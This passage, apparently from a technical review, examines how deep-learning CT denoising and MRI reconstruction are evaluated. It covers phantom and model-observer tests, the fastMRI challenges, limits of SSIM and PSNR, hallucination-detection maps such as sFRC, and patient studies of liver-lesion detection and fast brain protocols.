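Suppose, for example, that a denoising program moves every pixel 15 HU closer to the local average, or sets it to the average if the difference is smaller than 15 HU. At four times the dose, the noise halves, so a shift of only 7.5 HU is enough.

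| Structure | True contrast | Contrast after denoising | At four times the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rod | 120 HU | 105 HU (88%) | 112.5 HU (94%) |
| Lesion | 30 HU | 15 HU (50%) | 22.5 HU (75%) |
| Faint lesion | 10 HU | 0 HU | 2.5 HU (25%) |

The effect also depends on the surrounding tissue. If the faint lesion lies in tissue that is already 20 HU above the local average, the lesion comes out at 15 HU and the tissue at 5 HU, which preserves the full 10 HU contrast. A real network follows far more complicated rules, so a physicist cannot calculate its effect on one structure from its effect on another.

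Viry, Monnin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT*, found that the standard resolution test did not show a loss of contrast in small simulated lesions when GE's network was used with the sharp filters for lungs and bones. On the test object, a plastic rod 70 mm wide with a contrast of 120 HU, the network preserved resolution at every strength. They also scanned small calcium cylinders in material that imitates soft tissue. At high strength and 0.2 mGy, the smallest and least dense of the cylinders they analysed (3 mm wide) lost 82% of its contrast with the lung filter, while the largest and densest (5 mm) lost 10%. With the bone filter at 0.5 mGy, the losses were 70% and 19%. At the highest doses, no cylinder lost more than 11%.

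The same high-strength setting reduced noise by a factor of 2 to 2.9, so most cylinders were still easier for a model observer to detect. The exception was again the smallest and least dense cylinder. At 0.8 mGy with the lung filter, its detectability was 42% lower with the high-strength network than with GE's iterative method at 80% strength. With the bone filter, it was 45% lower at 3 mGy and 20% lower at 7 mGy. Viry and colleagues note that lung-cancer screening should use less than 1.5 mGy. For low-dose scans that look for small or subtle lesions, they recommend weaker network settings or the iterative method.

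Their model observer calculates detectability from separate measurements of resolution, noise and contrast, and takes the resolution from the large rod, which is a further approximation for a nonlinear method. They did not use human readers. They measured noise only at 0.8 mGy and above, so the cases with the largest contrast loss have no detectability value. They also caution that uniform phantoms "cannot reproduce the complexity of human anatomy".

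Denoising can affect high-contrast lesions more than fainter ones. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) used a model observer to test 27 denoising networks, which combined three designs, three ways of training and three random starting points. Lesions with a contrast of 160 HU, the highest in the test, became harder to detect with all 27 networks, by 7% to 8% on average. At two lower contrasts, the networks trained with clean reference images improved detection by about 2%. A test at only one contrast would have missed this difference.

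### Adult networks on child-sized phantoms

Body size also changes a network's input. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has built digital phantoms ranging from the size of a newborn to that of a large adult. Nelson, Kc and colleagues used an early version in *Pediatric-Specific Evaluations for Deep Learning CT Image Reconstruction and Denoising* to test RED-CNN, a research denoiser they had trained on scans of seven adults. The network cut the noise from 48 to 11 HU on a simulated adult, but on a simulated newborn 112 mm across, the noise was 48 HU before and 49 HU after. Detection of faint lesions by a model observer did not improve at the smallest sizes.

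The abstract of *Pediatric-Specific Evaluations for Deep Learning CT Denoising* reports an average noise reduction of 60% for adults and attributes the poorer results in small phantoms to the field of view. A CT image usually has 512 × 512 pixels, whatever area it covers, so a grain of noise 1.3 mm wide spans about two pixels in an image 340 mm wide and five or six in an image 120 mm wide. A network that has learned to remove fine grain may treat the coarser grain as anatomy. Nelson's *Noise Texture Augmentation Improves Pediatric Generalizability in Deep Learning CT Denoising Models* reports that varying the noise texture during training improves the results on children.

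The team repeated the noise measurements on digital phantoms with realistic child anatomy and found the same trend, so uniform phantoms were adequate for this question. But the failure may not apply to commercial products. The 2026 review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a child-phantom study of GE's high-strength network that estimated dose reductions of about 75% for the chest and 50% for the abdomen, compared with an iterative method. Buyers often cannot check whether a network's training data included children. Su and colleagues, for instance, say nobody can independently verify the size and sources of the training data for Neusoft's network.

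FDA's *Pediatric IQ Phantoms*, the documentation for the published version of the digital phantoms, warns that a phantom test may be biased for a network trained only on patients, because discs in water do not resemble its training images. The agency therefore offers the phantoms for comparing performance across body sizes and does not claim that they predict absolute performance in children.

### The FDA's test and the dispute over it

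For nonlinear CT methods in general, FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes a test that developers may use to support a claim of dose reduction. They scan a uniform cylinder with four faint discs, from 3 mm at 14 HU to 10 mm at 3 HU. A program called a channelized Hotelling observer reduces each image to a few numbers, one for each of several bands of coarse and fine detail. It then calculates

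d′ = √(Δvᵀ K⁻¹ Δv)

where Δv is the average difference in these numbers between images with and without a disc, and K is their covariance from image to image. The developer compares d′ for the new method at a low dose with d′ for a reference method at a higher dose. Because the program works on the finished images, it does not have to assume that resolution and noise combine as they would in a linear method. But it knows where each disc is, and the background is uniform. The FDA states that a dose reduction from this test "does not transfer directly to clinical tasks on specific patients".

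In August 2025, the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) asked the FDA to withdraw the test, acting for itself and for Xin He, an FDA scientist. PEER's *Demand for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2025) alleges that approved products are labeled as reducing dose by 50% to 82%, while data from 2018 supported only 0% to 25%. It also argues that the agency uses the observer to clear products without stating a clinical claim that an experiment could refute. FDA (2026) refused in May. It replied that the test is voluntary and only one of many things its reviewers consider, that scientists have accepted such observers for over two decades, and that the test alone is "insufficient to make patient or disease specific claims". PEER has asked the agency to reconsider.

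The complaint mostly concerns iterative methods, and its figures are allegations. The lower range is plausible for those methods, because Njølstad and colleagues cite several phantom studies in which iterative reconstruction preserved human readers' detection of faint lesions only up to a dose reduction of about 25%. For GE's network, a model observer has not given clearly higher estimates of the possible dose reduction than human readers have. Njølstad and colleagues cite a model-observer estimate by Racine and colleagues of 25% at medium strength and 33% at high strength, compared with an iterative method at 60% strength. In Njølstad and colleagues' own study, the estimates from human readers were 21% and 42%, compared with the same kind of method at 50% strength.

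## Image-quality scores compared with radiologists' judgements

In the liver and neck phantoms, researchers knew where every lesion was and could count how many the readers found. Studies of MRI reconstruction usually report SSIM or PSNR instead, so their claims depend on whether images with better scores also show disease better. The fastMRI challenges of 2019 and 2020 collected scores and radiologists' opinions on the same reconstructions. The networks in those challenges are now old, but such comparisons are still rare.

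### The 2019 challenge: knees

*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell et al., 2020) describes a competition based on raw data from 1,594 knee scans. The organisers deleted k-space lines from complete scans and asked teams to reconstruct the images. The competition had separate tracks for multi-coil data at R = 4, multi-coil data at R = 8 and simulated single-coil data at R = 4. The organisers included R = 8 to see how the methods would fail and did not expect clinically acceptable images from it.

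The organisers received 33 entries, all based on supervised machine learning. The average SSIM was 0.924 for multi-coil data at R = 4, 0.895 at R = 8 and 0.707 for single-coil data. Seven radiologists compared the four entries with the highest SSIM in each track against the images from the complete data and ranked them by overall quality. The organisers chose the winner by average rank because they thought the scores gave limited insight into diagnostic quality.

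One knee in the R = 4 track had a subtle osteophyte (a small outgrowth of bone) under the cartilage that was not visible in the accelerated reconstructions. The organisers of the next challenge wrote that all the 2019 entries began to miss abnormalities at R = 8, although the average SSIM was only 0.029 lower than at R = 4.

### The 2020 challenge: brains

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports on the second competition, which used 7,299 brain scans. The organisers held back the complete data of 894 scans for the final test, with 303 for a track at fourfold acceleration (R = 4), 262 for a track at R = 8 and 329 for a new "transfer" track. Teams could train only on fastMRI data, which came from Siemens scanners, but in the transfer track they had to reconstruct scans from GE and Philips machines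 at R = 4.

The three entries with the highest SSIM in each track became finalists. A neuroradiologist then chose six cases per track, with subtler abnormalities for the 4× track and more obvious ones for the 8× track. The abnormalities included tumours, strokes, white-matter lesions and the effects of surgery. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience, who did not know which team had made which image, ranked the finalists' images by how well they showed the abnormality. They used the image reconstructed from the complete data as a reference. The Philips scans came from volunteers, so the radiologists judged small age-related changes in those instead.

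| Track | Team | Average SSIM | Radiologists' average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| 4× | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| 4× | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| 8× | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| 8× | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| 8× | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

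The radiologists' rankings largely matched the SSIM rankings. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also had the best average rank from the radiologists, and the organisers found a similar relation for PSNR and normalised error. The radiologists reversed the SSIM order of ATB and Neurospin in the 4× and 8× tracks, but the two teams' SSIM values differed by only 0.001 and 0.002.

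The challenge is weaker support for SSIM than it looks. One team was best in every track by both SSIM and the radiologists' judgements, so the 18 cases mostly repeat one comparison. The radiologists also saw only entries already selected by SSIM, so the challenge could not have identified a method that preserved lesions well but had a low SSIM. All the finalists had trained their networks at least partly to increase SSIM or a variant of it.

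The selection also depended on parts of the image that contain no patient. The reference images have noise in the air around the head, and reproducing that noise raises a method's SSIM. The team HungryGrads set the air to almost zero and got an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.5. The organisers estimate that this lowered its SSIM by about 0.3, which is 75 times the gap between the first two finalists in the 4× track. When they recalculated SSIM without the background, HungryGrads would still not have reached the final, but ATB would have become a finalist in the transfer track. In 2019, one team had used a separate network to put the noise back into its images.

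### How far the radiologists agreed with each other

The organisers measured agreement among the radiologists with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. If m readers rank n images, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each image's rank total and the average total. If six radiologists rank three images in the same order, the totals are 6, 12 and 18, so S = 72 and W = 1. If the three totals are equal, W = 0.

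The average W was 0.457 in the 4× track, 0.386 in the 8× track and 0.781 in the transfer track. Six radiologists ranking at random would have an average W of about 0.17 (1/6). Without ties, the average rank correlation between two radiologists is (6W − 1)/5, which is about 0.35, 0.26 and 0.74 for the three tracks.

Muckley and colleagues attribute most of the radiologists' disagreement in the 4× and 8× tracks to ATB and Neurospin, whose images had almost the same SSIM. When they reviewed the cases on which the radiologists disagreed, they found that all three finalists tended to show the main abnormality about equally well. The low W values therefore do not show that the radiologists were careless. W also does not directly measure how well SSIM matches the radiologists' judgements, because it compares the radiologists only with each other.

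### False structures in high-scoring images

The organisers present examples of hallucinations from all three tracks. In the 4× track, Neurospin's network added a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the magnetic field. In the 8× track, ATB's network added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and blurred the edge of a tumour-like mass. In the transfer track, ResoNNance's network added what looked like a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a prominent vessel. Some networks made an abnormality look more like normal anatomy.

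Muckley and colleagues call hallucinated features "not acceptable and especially problematic if they mimic normal structures". The structure may not exist, or the tissue that looks normal may be diseased. The images with these errors had high SSIM scores, so the organisers concluded that a high score does not rule out hallucinations.

Several radiologists said that none of the images in the 8× and transfer tracks would be acceptable. Sharpness ratings support this view. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4, where 3 would affect diagnosis, Neurospin averaged 2.72 and ATB 2.56 at 8×, while the winner, AIRS Medical, averaged 1.89. AIRS Medical's SSIM at 8× was 0.952, only 0.007 below Neurospin's at 4×. At 4×, several radiologists found that the finalists' images showed the abnormality similarly. SSIM can therefore help rank methods on the same scans, but it did not give a threshold above which radiologists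 would accept an image.

The examples do not show how often the networks hallucinated. The organisers did not know of an automatic way to detect false structures, and the radiologists judged only six cases per track. All the fast scans were simulated, and the organisers recommend confirming the results with actual shortened scans before any clinical use.

### Why a lost lesion hardly changes the score

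Mai and colleagues calculate how much of the mean squared error (MSE) behind a PSNR value comes from a lesion. Let f be the share of the image volume that the lesion occupies. Then

MSE = f · MSE(lesion) + (1 − f) · MSE

Let r be the error inside the lesion divided by the error elsewhere, r = MSE(lesion) / MSE. Substituting gives

MSE = MSE · (1 + f(r − 1))

If the method reconstructs the lesion as well as everything else, r = 1 and the bracket equals 1. If it erases the lesion, r is large. The maximum brightness is the same in both cases, so the change in PSNR is

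|ΔPSNR| = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Their main example is a lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain, with a volume of 100 mm³. This is a sphere 5.8 mm across, large enough for an ordinary scan to show. In a brain of 1.4 litres, f = 100 / 1,400,000, or about 0.00007. With r = 100,

|ΔPSNR| = 10 log₁₀(1 + 0.00007143 × 99) ≈ 0.03 dB

The result ranges from 0.036 dB for a 1.2-litre brain to 0.027 dB for a 1.6-litre brain. A 500 mm³ cortical infarct would change PSNR by about 0.15 dB, and a 5 mm³ microhaemorrhage would change it by less than 0.002 dB.

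These numbers are calculated, not measured on a reconstruction. They assume that the squared error is uniform outside the lesion and 100 times as large inside it (r = 100). The result depends heavily on r. If the typical error elsewhere is 1% of the maximum brightness (a PSNR of 40 dB), r = 100 corresponds to erasing a lesion that differs from its surroundings by 10% of the maximum. A difference of 30% gives r = 900 and a change of 0.27 dB, and a difference of 50% gives r = 2,500 and a change of 0.71 dB. Acute infarcts can be very bright on diffusion-weighted MRI, so 0.03 dB is an example, not an upper limit.

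The same formula gives the 0.4 dB loss for the small knee lesion in the first section, with f = 25/102,400 and r = 400. That lesion occupies a larger share of the image because the calculation covers a single slice. Averaging over patients reduces the effect further. If one test scan in 20 contains a lesion, and a method erases it and lowers that scan's PSNR by 0.27 dB, the average PSNR falls by about 0.014 dB.

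Papers usually report PSNR to two decimal places, so a reader could see a change of 0.03 dB but could not tell that a missing infarct had caused it, since a little extra noise would do the same. Mai and colleagues conclude that 0.03 dB is below the usual reporting precision, which is not quite right, because the review itself gives that precision as 0.01 dB.

Squared error also ignores whether an error makes the image too bright or too dark. Darkening a bright lesion gets the same penalty as adding an equally large bright spot to healthy tissue, although the first may hide a stroke and the second may lead to an unnecessary examination. Some researchers therefore give errors inside marked lesions more weight in training. The review recommends an easier step that needs no new data. Authors would state, next to their PSNR, how much it would change if the method erased the smallest lesion they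 claim to preserve.

### How often studies record both

If scores cannot reveal a lost lesion, researchers have to compare them with what radiologists see. The review, a preprint from August 2026, covers 263 studies of brain MRI published between 1995 and 2026. Only 18 (6.8%) report both a score and a reader assessment on the same data. None reports a rank correlation between a pixel-based score and radiologists' diagnostic judgement for a learned reconstruction, and none uses a model observer of the kind physicists apply to CT phantoms.

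The closest evidence in the review comes from Tang and colleagues, who trained networks to predict which of two images radiologists would prefer. The networks matched the radiologists' rankings in 75% to 79% of cases, while the radiologists agreed with one another in about 62%. When radiologists rated images on a fixed scale instead of ranking them, agreement fell from about 70% to 25%. However, the images were artificially corrupted, so the result may not apply to the subtler errors of reconstruction networks.

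Studies of the methods that most often raise concerns about hallucination rarely include reader assessments. Of 80 studies on generative models, 31 mention hallucination or instability, but only 9 include a reader assessment. Of 17 studies on self-supervised methods, which train without complete reference scans, 8 mention hallucination or instability and none includes a reader assessment. Across the whole collection, the share of studies with reader assessments fell from 32% before 2020 to 18% in 2020–2022, then rose to 21%.

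Mai and colleagues attribute part of this to access to data. Engineers work with public collections of raw k-space, while hospitals have patients and radiologists but seldom the raw data. Only 13 of the 263 studies both release code and include readers. The studies name eleven public data sets, none assembled for acute stroke or brain haemorrhage. fastMRI+, a set of expert labels added to fastMRI, marks 30 kinds of brain abnormality but no haemorrhages, and its label for lacunar infarcts does not separate new from old. A team that hired radiologists would therefore still have no public raw data to test whether its method erases a fresh infarct.

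The review team acknowledges that its counts need care. It assigned most categories from titles, abstracts and index terms, so the figures are lower bounds. For example, 39 of the 57 studies with readers appear to report no pixel-based score, which the team calls implausible. Even if all 57 had reported one, the share of studies with both would be 21.7%, and it could be somewhat higher if other studies mention readers only in their full text. The team did not check how consistently its members assigned the categories. It also did not search for model observers, so the absence of such studies may partly reflect the search. It could not obtain 81 reports, and among recent studies, 52% of those behind subscriptions had reader assessments, against 15% of the openly accessible ones.

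The review measures how researchers test their methods. It does not estimate how often those methods lose lesions.

### Mapping errors in the null space

Unlike an average score, a map can show where an image may be wrong. The error of a reconstruction, x̂ − x, splits into a measured part and a null-space part, (I − A⁺A)(x̂ − x), just as an image does. Bhadra and colleagues used this split in 2021 to develop a null-space hallucination map, which shows false structure caused by unsuitable assumptions, such as those a network learns from the wrong kind of patient. A separate error map shows inaccuracies from other causes, including noise, a wrong forward model or badly chosen settings.

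The maps come from the singular value decomposition of the forward operator A, which breaks A into separate image patterns and shows how strongly the scanner records each one. Patterns with zero strength belong to the null space. Patterns too weak to recover reliably, like the faint stripe in the four-pixel example, also count as unmeasured.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the FDA tested these maps in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*. They took five brain images from a study of children with epilepsy, simulated an acceleration of R = 3, and reconstructed the images with a U-Net that Bhadra and colleagues had trained on adult brains. The maps marked false structure in the folds of the brain but missed a place where the U-Net had removed a sulcus and distorted the surrounding folds. The FDA team found that error by comparing the image with the original.

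The method has several practical limits:

- The null-space map needs the true object, so it works in simulations or when a complete scan exists.
- It needs A. For a 320 × 320 image, the matrix A⁺A has about 10 billion entries, or 84 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Single-coil MRI on a regular grid avoids this, because applying A⁺A only means deleting the skipped k-space lines from the Fourier transform.
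- Someone has to choose a threshold above which an error counts as a hallucination, and there is no general rule for this.

Researchers can still calculate the null-space part of the reconstruction itself without the true object. The resulting map shows where to check the image, but not whether the content there is correct. None of the 263 studies in the review used such a map. Mai and colleagues add that outsiders cannot make one for a commercial scanner, because it exports finished images but normally not the k-space data or coil sensitivities.

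### Comparing small patches: sFRC

Kc and colleagues developed a method that does not need A. They call it scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC). It compares small patches of a reconstruction with the same patches of a reference image:

1. Take a patch, usually 48 or 64 pixels wide, from the same position in both images and calculate its Fourier transform.
2. Group the Fourier values into rings around the centre, so that each ring contains patterns of about the same fineness. For each ring, calculate how well the two patches agree:

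   FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier values of the two patches, and the star marks the complex conjugate. Identical patches have an FRC of 1. The team found the frequency at which the FRC fell below a set level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI, and flagged the patch if this frequency was at or below a second limit, the hallucination threshold.

To set the hallucination threshold, experts mark patches that contain hallucinations. The threshold is slightly above the highest frequency at which any of these patches failed in step 3, so sFRC flags all of them. For MRI, the team instead adjusted the settings until the flagged areas overlapped best with the maps of Bhadra and colleagues on one image. In both cases, the final threshold was about a third of the highest frequency the image could contain.

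The CT tests used two generative networks that enlarge images from a quarter of the resolution, SRGAN and the more advanced SR-WGAN. Both networks trained on scans of six patients and then enlarged 188 images of a seventh. The MRI tests used the four remaining images of children's brains. In the table, "smooth" and "sharp" are the filters used to make the CT images.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
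|---|---|---|---|
| SRGAN, smooth CT | 36.74 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| SR-WGAN, smooth CT | 39.93 | 0.970 | 4.2% |
| SRGAN, sharp CT | 33.72 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN, sharp CT | 36.05 | 0.878 | 7.5% |
| Complete MRI data | 30.54 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| Zero-filled MRI, R = 3 | 27.67 | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| U-Net, MRI, R = 3 | 28.18 | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| Total variation, MRI, R = 3 | 28.13 | 0.93 | 21.4% |

SR-WGAN had better PSNR and SSIM than SRGAN on both kinds of CT image, but sFRC flagged more of its patches. Kc and colleagues say this may mean that SR-WGAN hallucinates more, or only that sFRC raised more false alarms. The results for different filters are easier to interpret. SRGAN had trained on smooth images, and the number of flagged patches rose from 451 to 787 when the team gave it sharp ones. In one sharp image, SRGAN showed fat as air, a serious error because radiologists are trained to look for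 small amounts of air where there should be none.

On MRI, sFRC flagged almost as many patches from total-variation reconstructions as from the U-Net's, so the hallucinations it detects are not limited to neural networks. The flagged errors in the U-Net's images included a lost sulcus, thickened grey matter and dark bands.

sFRC flags any strong disagreement with the reference, so its rates include more than invented content. A zero-filled image has no content in its null-space part, yet sFRC flagged 30.6% of its patches, which suffered from aliasing and lost detail. The formula also divides by the strength of both patches, so if a method halves every value in a ring, the FRC is still 1. A network that uniformly fades a lesion and its surroundings could therefore pass, even if the lesion becomes too faint to see.

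The team found several errors that sFRC missed. On one CT slice, it failed to flag obvious hallucinations, probably because they were spread over several patches, although it flagged the same areas in nearby slices. It also missed a structure near the third ventricle that total variation had not preserved. Both sFRC and the null-space maps missed some distorted folds. Patches of 96 pixels or more hid small errors among correct tissue, while patches of 32 pixels or less caused too many false alarms.

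The flagged share also depends on the settings. For a network that reconstructs CT images from only 36 angles, sFRC flagged nothing when the threshold was about 32% of the highest frequency. When the team raised the threshold to 48% and used smaller patches, sFRC flagged several regions, and an FDA medical officer confirmed errors in them, including changes to the bowel and blurred soft tissue. So a developer could report a rate of zero by choosing a lenient threshold. Kc and colleagues propose plotting the rate over a range of thresholds, but they have not yet validated such curves.

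The evidence for sFRC is also limited because the five CT images used to set its threshold came from the same patient as the test images. The medical officer who reviewed the flagged regions was not blinded to the result, and the team did not report what share of all hallucinations sFRC finds or what share of its flags are false. Estimating these shares properly would require several radiologists to label both flagged and unflagged patches.

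The team also tried simpler scores, SSIM and normalised error, on individual patches. Neither reliably separated patches with hallucinations from those without, even when the team applied them to separate frequency bands, so these scores have weaknesses beyond averaging over the whole image. The Hallucination Index of Tivnan and colleagues measures the distance between two distributions of images as a single number. On the four MRI scans, the U-Net's images at R = 3 scored slightly better than the images from complete data (0.230 against 0.264, where lower is better).

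sFRC can't check a fast scan of a new patient, because it needs a reference image from a complete scan of the same person. Kc and colleagues intend it for developers, who can use it on test data to find suspicious regions and show them to experts.

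## Studies of patients and reports from clinical use

A patient in ordinary care has only one scan, so there is nothing to compare it with. Researchers can instead scan consenting patients twice in one visit, once in the usual way and once with less radiation or in less time. Radiologists then look for disease in both sets of images without knowing which is which. Several of the CT studies are about liver metastases, tumours that have spread there from another organ. These are often small and close in brightness to the surrounding tissue, and finding one can change a patient's treatment. The MRI studies mostly compare fast and slow brain protocols.

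### Liver lesions at three radiation doses

Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, tested GE's network in patients. They scanned 44 people with known liver metastases three times each during a single injection of contrast agent, at average doses of 14.2 mGy (standard), 7.8 mGy (medium) and 5.1 mGy (low). They reconstructed every scan with GE's iterative method at 50% strength and with the network at high strength, two of the settings that the group had compared in the liver phantom.

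Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, searched all six sets of images. They did not know the dose or the method and could not see the patient's other scans. A third radiologist decided which lesions were real, using the standard-dose scan and all the patient's earlier and later imaging. The analysis covers 348 lesions of up to 20 mm (297 metastases and 51 benign lesions). A lesion counted as detected if either of the first two radiologists marked it with at least intermediate confidence.

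| | Standard dose, iterative | Standard dose, network | Medium dose, iterative | Medium dose, network | Low dose, iterative | Low dose, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the liver (HU) | 11.2 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio, liver to muscle | 5.6 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Found, over 10 mm (of 115) | 104 (90%) | 105 (91%) | 92 (80%) | 99 (86%) | 99 (86%) | 100 (87%) |
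| Found, over 5 and up to 10 mm (of 169) | 142 (84%) | 142 (84%) | 98 (58%) | 99 (59%) | 81 (48%) | 89 (53%) |
| Found, up to 5 mm (of 64) | 43 (67%) | 42 (66%) | 32 (50%) | 29 (45%) | 21 (33%) | 16 (25%) |
| Found, all (of 348) | 289 (83%) | 289 (83%) | 222 (64%) | 227 (65%) | 201 (58%) | 205 (59%) |

At each dose, the readers found almost the same number of lesions with both methods, although the network's images had about 40% less noise. Dose had a much larger effect on the number found. The low-dose network images had less noise than the standard-dose iterative images (8.8 against 11.2 HU) and a higher contrast-to-noise ratio, yet the readers found 84 fewer lesions in them. Only four of those 84 were larger than 10 mm. In one patient, both readers found a 9 mm metastasis on the standard-dose iterative images and missed it on the medium-dose and low-dose network images.

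Lesions of up to 5 mm were the only group in which the iterative method detected more lesions than the network at every dose. This would fit the phantom measurements in which the same network at high strength removed most of the contrast from the smallest cylinders. But the differences are one, three and five lesions, and the paper reports no significant difference between the methods at any dose.

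The network did not lead radiologists to report more false lesions in the study's patients. Over the three doses, the readers marked 64 false lesions on the iterative images and 59 on the network's. These were blood vessels, bile ducts, and areas with unusual blood flow or fat content. The readers did recognise fewer benign lesions with the network. At the standard dose, they found and correctly classified 17 of the 51 benign lesions with the iterative method and 9 with the network. At the low dose, the numbers were 14 and 12. With so few benign lesions, this difference may be due to chance.

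The phantom results had suggested a larger benefit. At 5 mGy, the high-strength network raised the phantom readers' share of correct answers by 5.2 percentage points compared with the iterative method. In patients at almost the same dose, it raised the share of lesions found by 1.1 points. These percentages measure different tasks, because the phantom readers only had to choose between two images, so the estimated dose saving is easier to compare. Based on the phantom results, the network should have matched the iterative method with 42% less dose. In patients, readers found 62 fewer lesions with the network at the medium dose, 46% below the standard dose, than with the iterative method at the standard dose.

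Two features of the design may exaggerate the effect of dose. The reduced-dose scans came after the standard one, when the liver had lost some contrast agent and was 6 to 7 HU darker. The team cannot exclude an effect of this delay but considers dose the main cause, because lesions were also harder to see on the low-dose scan than on the medium-dose one. The order of those two scans varied, and the liver differed by only 0.7 HU between them. The third radiologist also used the standard-dose scan to decide which lesions were real, which probably favoured that scan. Neither problem affects the comparison of the two methods at the same dose.

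That comparison has a different weakness, which is its size. The team planned for at least 235 lesions to rule out a loss of 5 percentage points. The number matches the usual formula for comparing two proportions with 80% power:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p) / 0.05²

where p is the share of lesions that readers find on the standard images. The team assumed p = 0.95, but the readers found 83%. With p = 0.83 the formula gives about 700 lesions, twice as many as the study had. The formula treats the two sets of images as independent. A study that shows the same lesions in both can manage with fewer, but how many fewer depends on how often the two methods disagree. The team's statistical model estimates that the odds of finding a lesion were 1.11 times as high with the network, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.49. The network may therefore be slightly better or slightly worse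 than the iterative method at the same dose.

### Images that radiologists preferred and lesions that they missed

An earlier study, *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (Jensen, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), assessed image quality and lesion detection separately. Fifty-one people with colorectal cancer were scanned twice during one breath hold, first with a standard scan at 34.9 mGy and filtered back projection, then at 12.2 mGy (65.1% less) with a learned reconstruction. Three radiologists looked for and classified lesions, stated their confidence and rated the images.

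The radiologists rated the low-dose images as better but missed more lesions on them, so a hospital that chose its protocol by those ratings would have chosen the one with worse detection. Metastases also had a higher contrast-to-noise ratio in the low-dose images (3.9 against 3.5). But of 65 lesions no larger than 5 mm, the radiologists found 63 on the standard images and 47 on the low-dose ones. They found the 96 larger lesions about equally well on both. Over all 161 lesions, they were right about 129 with the standard images and 108 with the low-dose ones, and they were less confident at the low dose.

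Radiology Business' *Deep learning decreases CT radiation dose by 65%* reported the same study as a success, but also quoted Corey Jensen's warning that CT quickly becomes inadequate for small, faint liver lesions as the dose falls. Both readings have some basis. For lesions larger than 5 mm, the study found no measurable loss from cutting the dose by two thirds.

Jensen and colleagues changed the dose and the method together, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the loss the network caused or prevented. Filtered back projection at 12.2 mGy might have revealed even fewer small lesions. Njølstad and colleagues partly addressed this by reconstructing every scan with both the iterative method and the network. Their standard dose of 14.2 mGy was close to the reduced dose in Jensen's study. The starting doses in the two studies differed by a factor of 2.5, so a percentage cut in dose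 means little unless the starting dose is also given.

Small lesions also disappear in low-dose scans reconstructed without a neural network. Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, concluded that even a modest dose reduction compromised the assessment of liver metastases and that iterative reconstruction could not make up for it. Szczykutowicz, Nett and colleagues (2021), in *Protocol Optimization Considerations for Implementing Deep Learning CT Reconstruction*, describe how this happened when iterative methods went on sale in 2009. After measurements in water phantoms had shown noise reductions of about 75%, radiologists tried large dose cuts on patients. The first results for blood vessels filled with contrast agent were promising, but lesions became harder to detect in routine abdominal scans.

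The more favourable results for learned CT come from smaller sets of lesions or from studies that also changed something else. Njølstad and colleagues cite Caruso and colleagues (2024), who studied 33 liver lesions no larger than 5 mm at a standard dose of 24.1 mGy. Radiologists found 32 with a medium-strength network and 26 with an iterative method (p = 0.031). A paired test gives this value if six lesions were visible only with the network and none only with the iterative method. One lesion visible only with the iterative method would have raised it to 0.125. Cao and colleagues (2024), also cited by Njølstad and colleagues, found no difference for 25 lesions of up to 10 mm. In the Oslo study, which had 233 lesions of that size, the standard-dose totals were 185 for the iterative method and 184 for the network.

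Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing with Dual-Energy CT* reports a dose reduction of up to 45% in a prospective study of liver metastases. The low-dose scans combined high-strength deep-learning reconstruction with dual-energy CT, which uses two X-ray energies and can simulate an image taken at a single, lower energy. Iodine looks brighter at low energy, so part of the benefit probably comes from dual-energy CT rather than the network.

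### Two-minute brain scans

MRI uses no ionizing radiation, so the benefits of a faster scan are that the patient has less time to move and the hospital can examine more people. For somebody who is confused, in pain or very young, a shorter scan may produce a better image than a complete one, and a fair assessment has to count the examinations that movement would otherwise have spoiled.

*Clinical Evaluation of a 2-Minute Ultrafast Brain MR Protocol* (2024) compares a fast and a conventional protocol in 66 adults from an emergency department and hospital wards, each scanned with both. The fast protocol took 2.1 minutes on average and the conventional one 10 minutes. Both included the main types of brain image, among them diffusion-weighted images, which show fresh strokes. Two neuroradiologists read the images without knowing the protocol, and the main diagnosis agreed in 65 of 66 cases (98.5%).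 They preferred the conventional protocol for its lower noise and smaller geometric distortion, but the fast one had significantly fewer motion artefacts. The flaws they saw hardly changed the diagnosis, whereas in the liver study radiologists preferred the images that hid small lesions.

Agreement on the main diagnosis is a less demanding test than a count of lesions. A patient with a large haemorrhage and a tiny second stroke would count as an agreement even if the fast scan did not show the second stroke. A patient whose brain looks normal on both scans also counts as an agreement, although there was no lesion to miss.

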